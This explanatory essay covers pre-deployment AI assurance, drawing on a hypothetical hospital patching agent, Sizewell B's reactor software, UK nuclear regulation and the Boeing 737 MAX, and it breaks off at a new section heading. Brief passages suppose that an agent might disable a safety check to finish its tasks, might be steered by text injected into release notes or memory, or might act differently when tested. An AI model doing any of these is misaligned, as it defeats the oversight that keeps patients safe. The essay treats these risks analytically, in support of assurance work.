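# Independent assurance of high-consequence AI before deployment

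## What it means to assure a system before it may act

Assurance means using evidence and argument to establish justified confidence that a system has the properties its developer claims. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have done this for decades because a failure in service can kill people. Assurance is independent when the person or body checking the developer's claims neither built the system nor gains from a favourable answer. It comes before deployment if a regulator, company board or customer can still read the findings and refuse to let the system act.

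AI developers are newer to the practice, and their systems now include agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools, running code or operating other systems. Suppose a hospital lets an agent install security patches on its network without human approval. Delaying a patch leaves open a hole that attackers can use, but installing it can restart or break a machine that a patient depends on.

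The US government is funding parts of this hypothetical agent. *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, an announcement from the federal health research agency ARPA-H, lists ten teams that share up to $43 million. The Georgia Institute of Technology plans to automate how hospitals develop, test and deploy fixes. Northeastern University is building digital copies of hospital devices so that staff can see what a patch would do to patient care. ARPA-H describes the goal on its programme page as an "autonomous cyber-threat solution".

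### Testing, verification, validation, audit and certification

The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A claim must be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, and it must include how long it holds, under what conditions, and with how much uncertainty. "The patching agent is safe" falls short because it doesn't define "safe" or give any of these limits. "For the next twelve months, on this hospital's network, the agent will interrupt no device that a patient is using" comes much closer, but it still lacks a figure for the uncertainty.

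Several related activities are mistaken for assurance but supply only part of it. Testing is one of them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. For example, a tester might install 500 patches on spare machines and count the failures. Applying that result to machines on a hospital ward requires a further argument.

Verification checks whether the developer built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system does what people need. An agent that installs every critical patch within 24 hours, as its specification demands, passes verification even if it restarts anaesthetic machines during surgery, a problem that validation should catch. Conformity assessors use the terms slightly differently, with verification confirming a claim about what has already happened and validation confirming that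 a claim about future use is plausible. Most of what a hospital wants to know before switching the agent on concerns future use.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the steps that makers of critical systems such as flight controls follow. Engineers describe the environment and the effects the system should have in it. They look for hazards, the circumstances in which the system could cause harm, and write safety requirements that eliminate or limit them. They then check that the requirements deal with every hazard, a step called requirements validation. They repeat this step because safeguards bring new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay can fail. Engineers then specify how the system works, implement it, and verify that both the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. They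 combine all of this in an assurance case for whoever grants permission to operate.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the industry's methods are fairly elementary (code review, automated analysis, testing). They trace the failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. This is a sweeping claim about a whole industry, but if it is even roughly right, much of the discussion of AI assurance is misdirected, since they find that it concentrates on testing and good development practice and gives little attention to the hazards of the particular setting where a system is used.

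An audit gathers information about something and judges it against requirements set beforehand. Certification is a third party's statement that something has been shown to meet stated requirements. It gives no legal guarantee by itself, and its value depends on how good those requirements are.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper contrast between audit and assurance, borrowed from business accounting. They use "audit" to mean examining what an AI system produces, mostly after deployment and to find fault. Assurance also examines the process behind the results, continues throughout the system's life and helps the developer improve it. Part of this contrast is terminology, since ISO/IEC also let an audit cover processes. Helping the developer is a real difference, but an uncomfortable one, because an assessor who helps repair a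 system will later assess some of their own work.

### Who checks, and who can refuse

ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works under the provider's control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that buys an AI agent or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

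People who write about AI often use "third-party" more loosely. Kim and colleagues mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which read literally would include another department of the same company. In ISO/IEC's sense, independence is freedom from another's control, and impartiality is objectivity about the result. A separate firm that gets all its income from one client could be independent but not impartial.

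An assessor, whatever its standing, only reports, while the power to refuse belongs to an authorising body. US federal agencies separate the two roles under *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Assessors examine a system's safeguards and record the deficiencies. The system's owner can repair some of them and ask for a reassessment, or attach a rebuttal, but the original findings stay on file unaltered. A senior official then reads the whole package and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the official refuses authorisation, the system does not go into operation, and if it is already running, all activity stops. An official who authorises the system explicitly accepts the risk, under NIST's definition. The authorisation comes with terms and conditions, and the official can withdraw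 it if the owner breaks them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the authorising official is a senior manager, usually in the organisation that wants the system, as a hospital's chief executive would be. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that the authority to approve often rests with the purchaser, or with a government body where the law requires one. For a ready-made product from a single company, they say only that the independence of whoever approves it "can be a relevant issue". Many AI models reach users as ready-made products of this kind.

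### The safety case

Developers need some way of setting out their reasons so that an assessor can attack them. The usual one is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as an orderly argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A very small one for the patching agent would run:

- Claim: on this hospital's network, the agent will not interrupt a device that a patient is using.
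- Argument: every patch passes through a separate gate, which blocks it if the device is in use or its status is unknown.
- Evidence: an outside team tried the gate on every device type the hospital owns, and it blocked every patch it should have blocked.

The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The reader might ask where the gate gets its information. If the wards update device status every ten minutes, a pump can go into use just after an update, and the gate will let the patch through. The claim is then false even though the evidence for it is still true. A specific doubt like this is called a defeater, and the developer must either answer it or leave it as remaining doubt.

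Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general problem as a gap between what someone has measured and what would be useful to know. A developer may have measured that the gate blocked every test patch, but the useful claim is that the gate will block every dangerous patch. To infer the second from the first, the developer needs a theory of why the tests represent the ward. Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

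Safety cases became popular after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed design rules did not make developers think comprehensively about safety. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

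The same authors distinguish a safety case from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A framework is a company's policy for all its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A safety case has to show why following that policy would keep one particular system's risk acceptable. Their sketch of a case for a frontier model requires the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. They offer the sketch to illustrate the form and do not vouch for the argument.

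### Model, system or organisation

Bloomfield and Rushby begin by asking "What is the system?", and much depends on the answer. For the patching agent, there are at least three possible answers. The system could be the model alone, meaning the trained network that reads and produces text. It could be the model together with its tools, credentials, memory and the gate. Or it could be the whole arrangement, including the technicians who answer the agent's alerts, the supplier who updates it and the managers who set its targets. ISO/IEC/IEEE favour this widest definition and count the personnel needed for operation and support as part of a complete system.

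The US Federal Aviation Administration has long certified aircraft, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because hazards lie in the environment, so the safety of software has no meaning until someone specifies where it will run.

Much AI evaluation still concerns the model alone. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains that a model-safety test supplies an input and treats the response as the main evidence, whereas an agent's safety depends on the combination of model, harness and environment. The harness is the software that lets the agent call tools, receive results and keep a memory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also criticises current assessments, because most suit language models that answer questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026)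 shares this criticism and urges organisations to measure an agent's reliability and safety continually rather than assume them because the underlying model is capable.

In the hospital example, evidence from testing the model in a chat does not carry over to its work as an agent. Asked in a chat whether it would restart a ventilator during surgery, the model refuses. As an agent, it receives only a device number and a list of overdue patches, with no mention of a ventilator. Testing the model alone can also understate the system's safety, since a mediocre model behind a strict gate may be safer than a good one without it. A gate that passes every laboratory test may still offer little protection if its warnings go to a technician who already gets hundreds a night. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers of a safety case from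 the AI company Google DeepMind also had to ask which system its claim was about.

### Six questions for any system

Once assessors have defined what they are assessing, they can ask the same six questions about a reactor's shutdown software, a driverless car or the patching agent. The questions cover intended authority, operational boundaries, failure modes, security, governance and residual risk.

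Intended authority covers the actions a system may take without a person approving each one. The hospital might let the agent install patches that a device's maker has signed and restart office computers afterwards, while a person still approves any action that affects a bedside device. Software that installs patches usually needs administrator rights, which also let it delete files and create accounts, so an assessor has to compare the agent's written permissions with what its credentials let it do.

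The operational boundary is the set of conditions in which that authority holds. For driverless cars, it is called the operational design domain. For the agent, the conditions could be that someone has already tried the patch on that type of device, no surgery is scheduled, and there is a working backup. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that reactor engineers protect the core by monitoring a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, rather than every detail. A hospital could similarly halt the agent whenever more than a handful of machines drop off the network. A boundary that the agent cannot detect causes worse problems, for instance when the inventory lists a ventilator as a printer.

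Failure modes are the ways a system can go wrong, through a fault, a mistake, misuse or aims that its developer did not intend. ISO/IEC/IEEE call a system's state dangerous if it leads to harm in combination with some state of the environment. For example, an infusion pump restarting is an emergency at a patient's bedside but only a nuisance in a store room. The agent might install the right patch on the wrong device. It might also install a bad patch on every device overnight, including the backups. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, so assessors cannot multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent. If the agent's training rewarded finishing tasks, it might switch off a check that prevents it from completing its patch list.

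In the classical usage of critical systems, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. For the agent, a security failure can become a safety failure, because an attacker who takes it over gains its authority. The attacker could use a forged patch, or could use text, since an agent reads trusted instructions and outside data in the same loop, as *Boiling the Frog* stresses. A sentence hidden in a release note could steer the agent, and so could a false entry planted in its memory weeks earlier.

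Governance covers who can switch the agent on, stop it or change it, and who answers for it. The night technician needs the power to halt it without calling a director. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, someone must decide whether the old approval still stands. Under NIST's framework, the approval can list the events that trigger a review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that safety audits of organisations are not common in AI, so an assessor may find little earlier evidence to build on.

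Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. A hospital has to compare it with the risk of delay. ARPA-H wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months, because patients are also at risk while the equipment remains vulnerable. Patients bear the risk in both cases, although someone else formally accepts it.

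### How good, and how far to trust it

Whether the remaining risk is low enough depends on how good the system has to be, which is another question Bloomfield and Rushby ask. For the worst aircraft failures, the usual requirement is a probability below one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by watching one machine. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the choice of a tolerable level as social and political, and note that people judge deaths from autonomous vehicles to be a hundred times less tolerable than deaths from human driving. The number of deployments also matters, because a fault that one hospital could tolerate may be unacceptable when a thousand hospitals run the same agent.

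Assessors judge separately how far to trust the system, based on their confidence in the assessment itself. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that the agent meets its target expects to be wrong about such conclusions one time in twenty. The confidence needed grows with the harm a wrong approval could do before anyone noticed, and with how hard that harm would be to undo. When confidence in a component stays low, engineers can add a guard, a simpler and better-understood part that checks the component's behaviour as it runs. The hospital's gate is a guard that checks whether a patient is using a device, which is much easier than deciding which patch the device needs.

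General-purpose AI is hard to assure under this scheme. A reactor's shutdown software has one job, a specification and code that engineers can read. A general-purpose model has no full specification, and its behaviour comes from training, so engineers cannot trace how it will act in each circumstance. This undermines both specification and verification. Its uses are also open-ended, so its developer cannot describe the environment, list the hazards or validate the safety requirements for a hospital it knows nothing about. The hospital could do those things, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. Assessors can then only test the model from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to give very low confidence. More than a year later, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* still found that models' internals were too poorly understood to support a rigorous safety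 evaluation.

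## Reactor protection software in British nuclear power

Britain's first attempt to assure software that shuts down a reactor led to years of argument, even though such software ought to be much easier to assure than a general-purpose AI model. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, uses a design by the American company Westinghouse. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that it was the first UK reactor with a computerised primary system for shutting it down when faults occur.

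A protection system monitors measurements from the plant. When one goes outside its limits, the system trips the reactor (shuts it down at once) without needing human approval, and starts emergency safety equipment. Betts and Welbourne (1992) describe two separate protection systems at Sizewell B, each with four channels that vote. Any two channels can trip the reactor, so a single broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one.

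Only the primary system used computers. In 1989 the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the computers would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The software would therefore have no backup for the rarest faults.

### The argument over Sizewell B

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the regulator at the time, could refuse permission to load fuel. In November 1990 a minister said it would do so until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard 1990). The operator, Nuclear Electric, was then planning to load fuel in December 1993, and it also needed consent to run the software. In 1991 a minister's answer in Hansard said the inspectors first wanted to see excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype to the finished product.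 The NII published its requirements, so outsiders could judge the company against them. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright 1992) describes a "special case procedure" that the NII had developed because software was so hard to assess.

The computer security magazine Virus Bulletin (1993) reported that the primary system's program had more than 100,000 lines. Besides testing the program, analysts examined its code without running it, a method called static analysis that Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. A test shows what a program does with one set of inputs, while static analysis can establish something about all inputs, such as that a calculation never divides by zero. Static analysis usually covers the source code that programmers write, but the protection system runs machine instructions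 stored in memory chips. Ward cites a paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on demonstrating that the source code and the machine instructions were equivalent.

In June 1992 the government's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations formally raised continuing concerns, according to The Independent, that the software was so complex that it would contain undetected design faults and that the backup did not cover every possible fault. The NII had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure.

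In January 1993 the British Computer Society published an open letter to the inspectorate. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reported that the society thought it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so errors might remain. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager, Roy White, answered that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. This was a fair answer, but it made the safety case rely more on the backup, which the advisers also doubted.

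A partial backup could still be reasonable, as some arithmetic shows. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since replaced the NII, gives typical figures for Sizewell B in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The primary system could fail on one demand in 1,000 and the secondary on one in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs protection. Suppose one fault occurs once a year and both systems guard against it. If they fail independently, the fault gets past both about once in ten million years. If a much rarer fault occurs once in 10,000 years and only the computerised primary system guards against it, that fault also gets through about once in ten million years. The reasoning holds only if engineers have judged correctly which faults are rare and the software really fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

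The NII replied that its inspectors were already addressing every safety issue the society had raised, and Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993). Officials answered about 300 postcards from the public (Hansard, 1993). The reactor started up in 1995.

That year the advisory committee set up a study group on computers in safety-critical roles. Its members included Bloomfield, who later wrote with Rushby about AI assurance. In its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the group broadly supported the use of computers but made only modest claims about what anyone could prove. It wrote that even fairly small programs must be assumed to contain design faults. A successful test is also weaker evidence about other cases than it is in other kinds of engineering, because software logic is discontinuous. A beam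 that carries ten tonnes will normally carry nine, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 correctly may still fail on 11. The group concluded that safety cases should not require more than the "quite modest" reliability that developers can demonstrate. It also wanted the organisations involved at Sizewell B to write down what they had learned while they still remembered it.

### Two legs

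ONR's guide on computer-based safety systems, NS-TAST-GD-046, closely follows what the NII demanded at Sizewell B. Under the guide, the case for such a system has two parts, production excellence and independent confidence-building.

To demonstrate production excellence, the developer must show that it worked well at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. It must apply accepted standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system validate it before it goes to the site. A further demonstration on site must show that the system works with the plant. For a reactor protection system, ONR suggests about twelve months of on-site testing before active commissioning. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in Somerset, ONR (2022) inspected the developer's use of a software tool, Funbase,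 by examining the people, the process and the product.

In independent confidence-building, a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software, preferably with different methods from the suppliers', and assesses the whole testing programme. For the most important systems, someone who took no part in these checks then judges whether they were rigorous enough. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will analyse the new station's code with MALPAS, a tool analysts had already used at Sizewell B. This analysis will be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

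If the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats them as evidence against the production process, since a process that let these through probably let others through too. The developer has to re-examine that process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. Fixing each failure as a tester finds it and then reporting a clean result would not satisfy this rule.

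The same guide covers security. ONR wants designers to avoid connections between a safety system and anything outside the facility, and to protect the software throughout the supply chain. Staff should be able to load only a complete, approved program, and to adjust settings only within the range that the safety case supports. Sizewell B already worked much like this, with operators able to change calibrations but not add code.

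ONR also limits the reliability that an operator may claim. By default, the operator can claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system. ONR deliberately set this default so low that an operator who wants to claim even one failure in ten has to build both legs. With both legs in place, the limit depends on how important the system is to safety. It is one failure in 100 demands for the lowest class, one in 1,000 for the middle class and one in 10,000 for the highest. ONR considers one in 10,000 the best claim that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based system, but it may accept a better figure if software engineering advances.

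### How many tests it takes

Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the software fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To have 95 per cent confidence, a tester chooses n so large that software this bad would pass every test no more than one time in twenty:

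(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50 per cent it becomes 0.7.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
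| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 million | 30 million | 46 million |

ONR's guide uses the figures of 46,000 and 7,000. ONR wants high confidence, such as 99 per cent, when the tests help to justify the equipment itself, but accepts 50 per cent for a best estimate in a risk model of the whole plant. At one test a minute, 30,000 tests take three weeks and 30 million take 57 years, so the last row of the table is impractical for most systems. The same arithmetic limits what road mileage can show about driverless cars.

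If a test fails, ONR expects the developer to correct the fault, retest the revised version and restart the count of passed tests, because the earlier passes were for a different version of the program.

The formula also assumes that no test affects another, so the system must begin each one in the same state. It assumes that the system's configuration matches the one in use at the plant, and that someone can tell whether the system responded correctly, which ONR warns can be hard. The method suits only systems that act on demand, not those that control something continuously.

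Above all, the tests must resemble real use, with each kind of demand appearing as often as it would at the plant. Suppose the testers left out a kind of demand that makes up 1 in 100 real demands, and the software always fails on it. The software could pass all 46,000 tests and still fail at the plant a hundred times more often than the developer claims. For a reactor, engineers can work out the likely mix of demands from the plant's design and operating history. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a general-purpose AI model, which may also behave differently when it detects a test.

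ONR's inspectors rely mainly on the quality of the software's development and on analysis of its code. They treat test statistics as supporting evidence, so even a perfect run of tests would not be enough on its own.

### When backups fail together

The Office for Nuclear Regulation puts the requirement for Sizewell B's whole protection system at one failure in ten million demands, a far lower rate than tests could show. The designers reached that figure by multiplying one failure in 1,000 demands for the computers by one in 10,000 for the backup.

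A common-cause failure would make this multiplication wrong. The chance that both systems fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. Suppose both design teams made the same wrong assumption about the plant, so the computers fail in one out of every ten cases in which the backup fails. The chance that both fail is then 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. This is a hundred times worse than the requirement, although each system is as reliable as its designers claimed.

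Adding channels that run the same program would not protect against a fault in that program. The vote fails only if at least three of the four channels fail together. If the hardware in each channel fails independently on one demand in 100, this happens on about four demands in a million. But if the shared program has a fault that appears on one demand in 1,000, all four channels may receive the same readings and fail together. The system then fails on about one demand in 1,000, however many channels it has.

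A second program by a different team helps less than one might expect, because some situations are hard for everyone. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on one in 100 of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one demand in 10,000 overall. If the two rates could simply be multiplied, both would fail on one demand in 100 million. But both fail on one in 10,000 of the hard demands, which is one in a million of all demands. This is a hundred times more often than multiplying the overall rates would give, even though neither team copied the other and the programs share no fault.

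Littlewood and colleagues concluded that claims of extremely high reliability from two supposedly independent programs "are not believable". ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question, despite much research. It therefore expects a simple backup that uses hardware instead of software if a plant needs a failure probability below one in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. An operator may propose two different computer systems, but must justify each case individually and have an independent assessor examine everything that could make them fail together.

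ONR is also wary of operators who add up many small safeguards. When several low-grade computer systems act in the same accident sequence, it allows a combined claim of no better than about one failure in ten. A developer that surrounds an AI model with several filters and monitors has the same difficulty claiming high reliability for the combination, particularly if similar models run all of them.

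### Deciding which risks to accept

In Britain, decisions about residual risk start from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure people's safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, an operator must take a further safety measure unless its cost and trouble would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

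British regulators combine this duty with limits on the risk that anyone should have to bear. These limits also go back to Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, as HSE (1992) recounts. ONR proposes the current version in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

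| Risk per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, all sources of risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public, all sources of risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of any one person from radiation in an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths from radiation in accidents at a site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

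Between the two levels, the risk is tolerable provided the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Below the lower level, ONR's inspectors do not ask for further improvements, as long as the estimate is credible.

The last row shows why a single computer system might not be enough. Suppose that a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and, pessimistically, that every failure to shut down kills 100 people. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then leaves a risk ten times the unacceptable level. If a backup lowers the failure rate to one in ten million, the risk falls to the level at which inspectors stop asking for further reductions. Buhl and colleagues use a similar figure in their sketch for a frontier AI model, but the nuclear case has a defined set of demands and a separate backup.

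ONR gives these levels no legal status. Inspectors use them to decide where to look, and the legal duty is still to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Littlewood and colleagues noted that this duty can be hard to apply to software. When the advisers criticised the backup at Sizewell B in 1992, Nuclear Electric answered that it would meet the ALARP requirement. An engineer can estimate how much risk a second valve removes and compare this with its price. It is much harder to estimate how much risk another year of code analysis would remove, so the two sides can accept the same principle and still disagree about when to stop analysing.

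The draft also advises inspectors not to accept a period of higher risk merely because it is short or because the average risk over a longer period looks low. ONR consulted on the draft from July to September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, ONR, 2026). The revision covers programmable safety systems (ONR, 2026), so the details of the two-leg rule may change.

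### Trying the rules on machine learning

ONR (2025) announced plans to use "AI-enhanced drafting" for the new principles. Under the draft principles, operators should check any part of a safety case that AI produced and tell readers where AI had a substantial influence.

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before a formal assessment. ONR ran one for AI in the plants and published the results in *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026). The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part, along with AI assurance specialists from the University of York and others. Four companies brought the applications: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the developer of Hinkley Point C. All the proposals used models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after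 training.

The first use was inspecting welds. A radiographer now checks X-ray images for defects that could cause a leak. Under the proposal, one AI component would separate clear images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. The radiographer would review only a sample of the decisions. The target is a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95 per cent confidence, which is already the industry standard. By the formula above, a system would meet it by catching 29 such defects in a row. This is a small number, but the participants pointed out that examples are scarce because manufacturers make so few bad welds. Another difficulty is that a missed defect would end up among the cleared images, which the radiographer would check only from time to time.

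The second use was handling nuclear waste. In one version, a camera records drops of radioactive sludge, and the AI estimates how runny the sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to get at least two out of three drops right. In another version, the AI picks out particular items so that operators can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. It finds about 80 per cent of them so far, and a separate, non-AI gamma detector checks their radioactivity. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place, so the AI has to match that while working faster. Published estimates put the possible savings at £100 million to £500 million for the sludge system and more than £400 million for sorting.

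The participants sketched mock assurance cases around three claims: that the requirements are clear enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. The third claim is harder to support for AI than for ordinary software, because a change in the incoming data can alter performance even if the model is unchanged. They concluded that an operator would have to reassess the system before moving it to a new use. They also suggested starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence builds up. Operators will need enough in-house expertise to question suppliers, and few in the nuclear sector have it today.

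ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it did not approve them. It had limited information, neither use had a finished design, and it states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would assess any real application. In most of the examples, other steps could also catch some of the AI's mistakes, so the exercise did not show how ONR would treat an AI system whose failure nothing else could correct.

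ONR had also commissioned research on that harder problem from the consultancy Adelard, where Bloomfield worked when he sat on the 1990s study group. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) proposes that assessors consider an "AI-modulated system", meaning the AI component together with the people, data, training, monitors and other equipment that shape what it does. Adelard chose this term over "AI-enabled" because "AI-enabled" implies that adding AI is an improvement, even if no one has shown that it is.

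Both legs of the nuclear rule are weaker when Adelard applies them to AI. Production excellence depends on tracing each requirement through the design into the code, but in machine learning the training data largely replace written requirements. There is also little settled good practice to follow. Correcting one error usually means retraining the model, which can change its behaviour on every other input, so all the tests must be repeated.

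Independent confidence-building must then rely mostly on testing the model from outside. A camera image can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a model may classify two nearly identical images differently, so success on the tested images is weak evidence that it will classify those in between correctly. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. It considers the lack of a clear specification and the limits of testing effectively insurmountable with today's technology for all but the simplest applications.

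Adelard does not rule out AI at nuclear sites. Under ALARP, an operator could justify an unreliable component if it removed more risk than it added, the remaining risk was tolerable, and no reasonable further measure was available. A robot that sometimes drops things might qualify if it kept people out of a highly radioactive room. Other parts of the system would need to contain the robot's mistakes, and Adelard warns against simply giving this job to a human supervisor. A supervisor helps only if they can recognise a problem in time to make the situation safe. Otherwise they may serve mainly as a "liability sink", someone to blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

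## The Boeing 737 MAX and a function given more authority

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner's flight-control software included a function that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the function if it acted wrongly. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful without redoing the safety assessment. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

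Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Specialists from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The two reports largely agree on the technical facts, although the first came from one political party and the FAA commissioned the second.

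### What the function did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing chose to update the 737, which dates from 1967, because it believed there was no time to design a new aircraft. The new engines were too large to hang under the 737's low wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

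The problem first appeared in an FAA-required test, a fast turn at a high angle of attack. As pilots pull back on the control column, the resistance they feel should change smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

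The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force exceeded set levels, which seldom happens on an airline flight. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that also acted at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in one activation.

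The redesign also removed a safeguard. Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In the first version, a faulty sensor could not trigger MCAS unless the G-force was also high. The joint review notes that Boeing extended MCAS to flight at 1 g, the force people feel in level flight. A high G-force could no longer be a condition there, so one faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down.

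Boeing had already built a more cautiously designed MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. According to the House committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### Grading failures

Civil aviation grades each possible failure by its effect and sets a maximum probability for each grade.

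| Grade | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a clearly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

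The grade also affects the design. Under FAA guidance, no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. Boeing graded the loss of MCAS as minor. It graded an unwanted activation during the test turn as hazardous, provided trained pilots recognised the problem and worked together.

A hazardous failure may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be within the relevant range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. It put the second probability at one in 1,000, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The joint review objected that the figure of one in 1,000 came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it in this way was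 not standard practice. The calculation also makes sense only if the same failure does much less harm outside that range, but in both crashes the problems began within minutes of take-off.

### Four seconds

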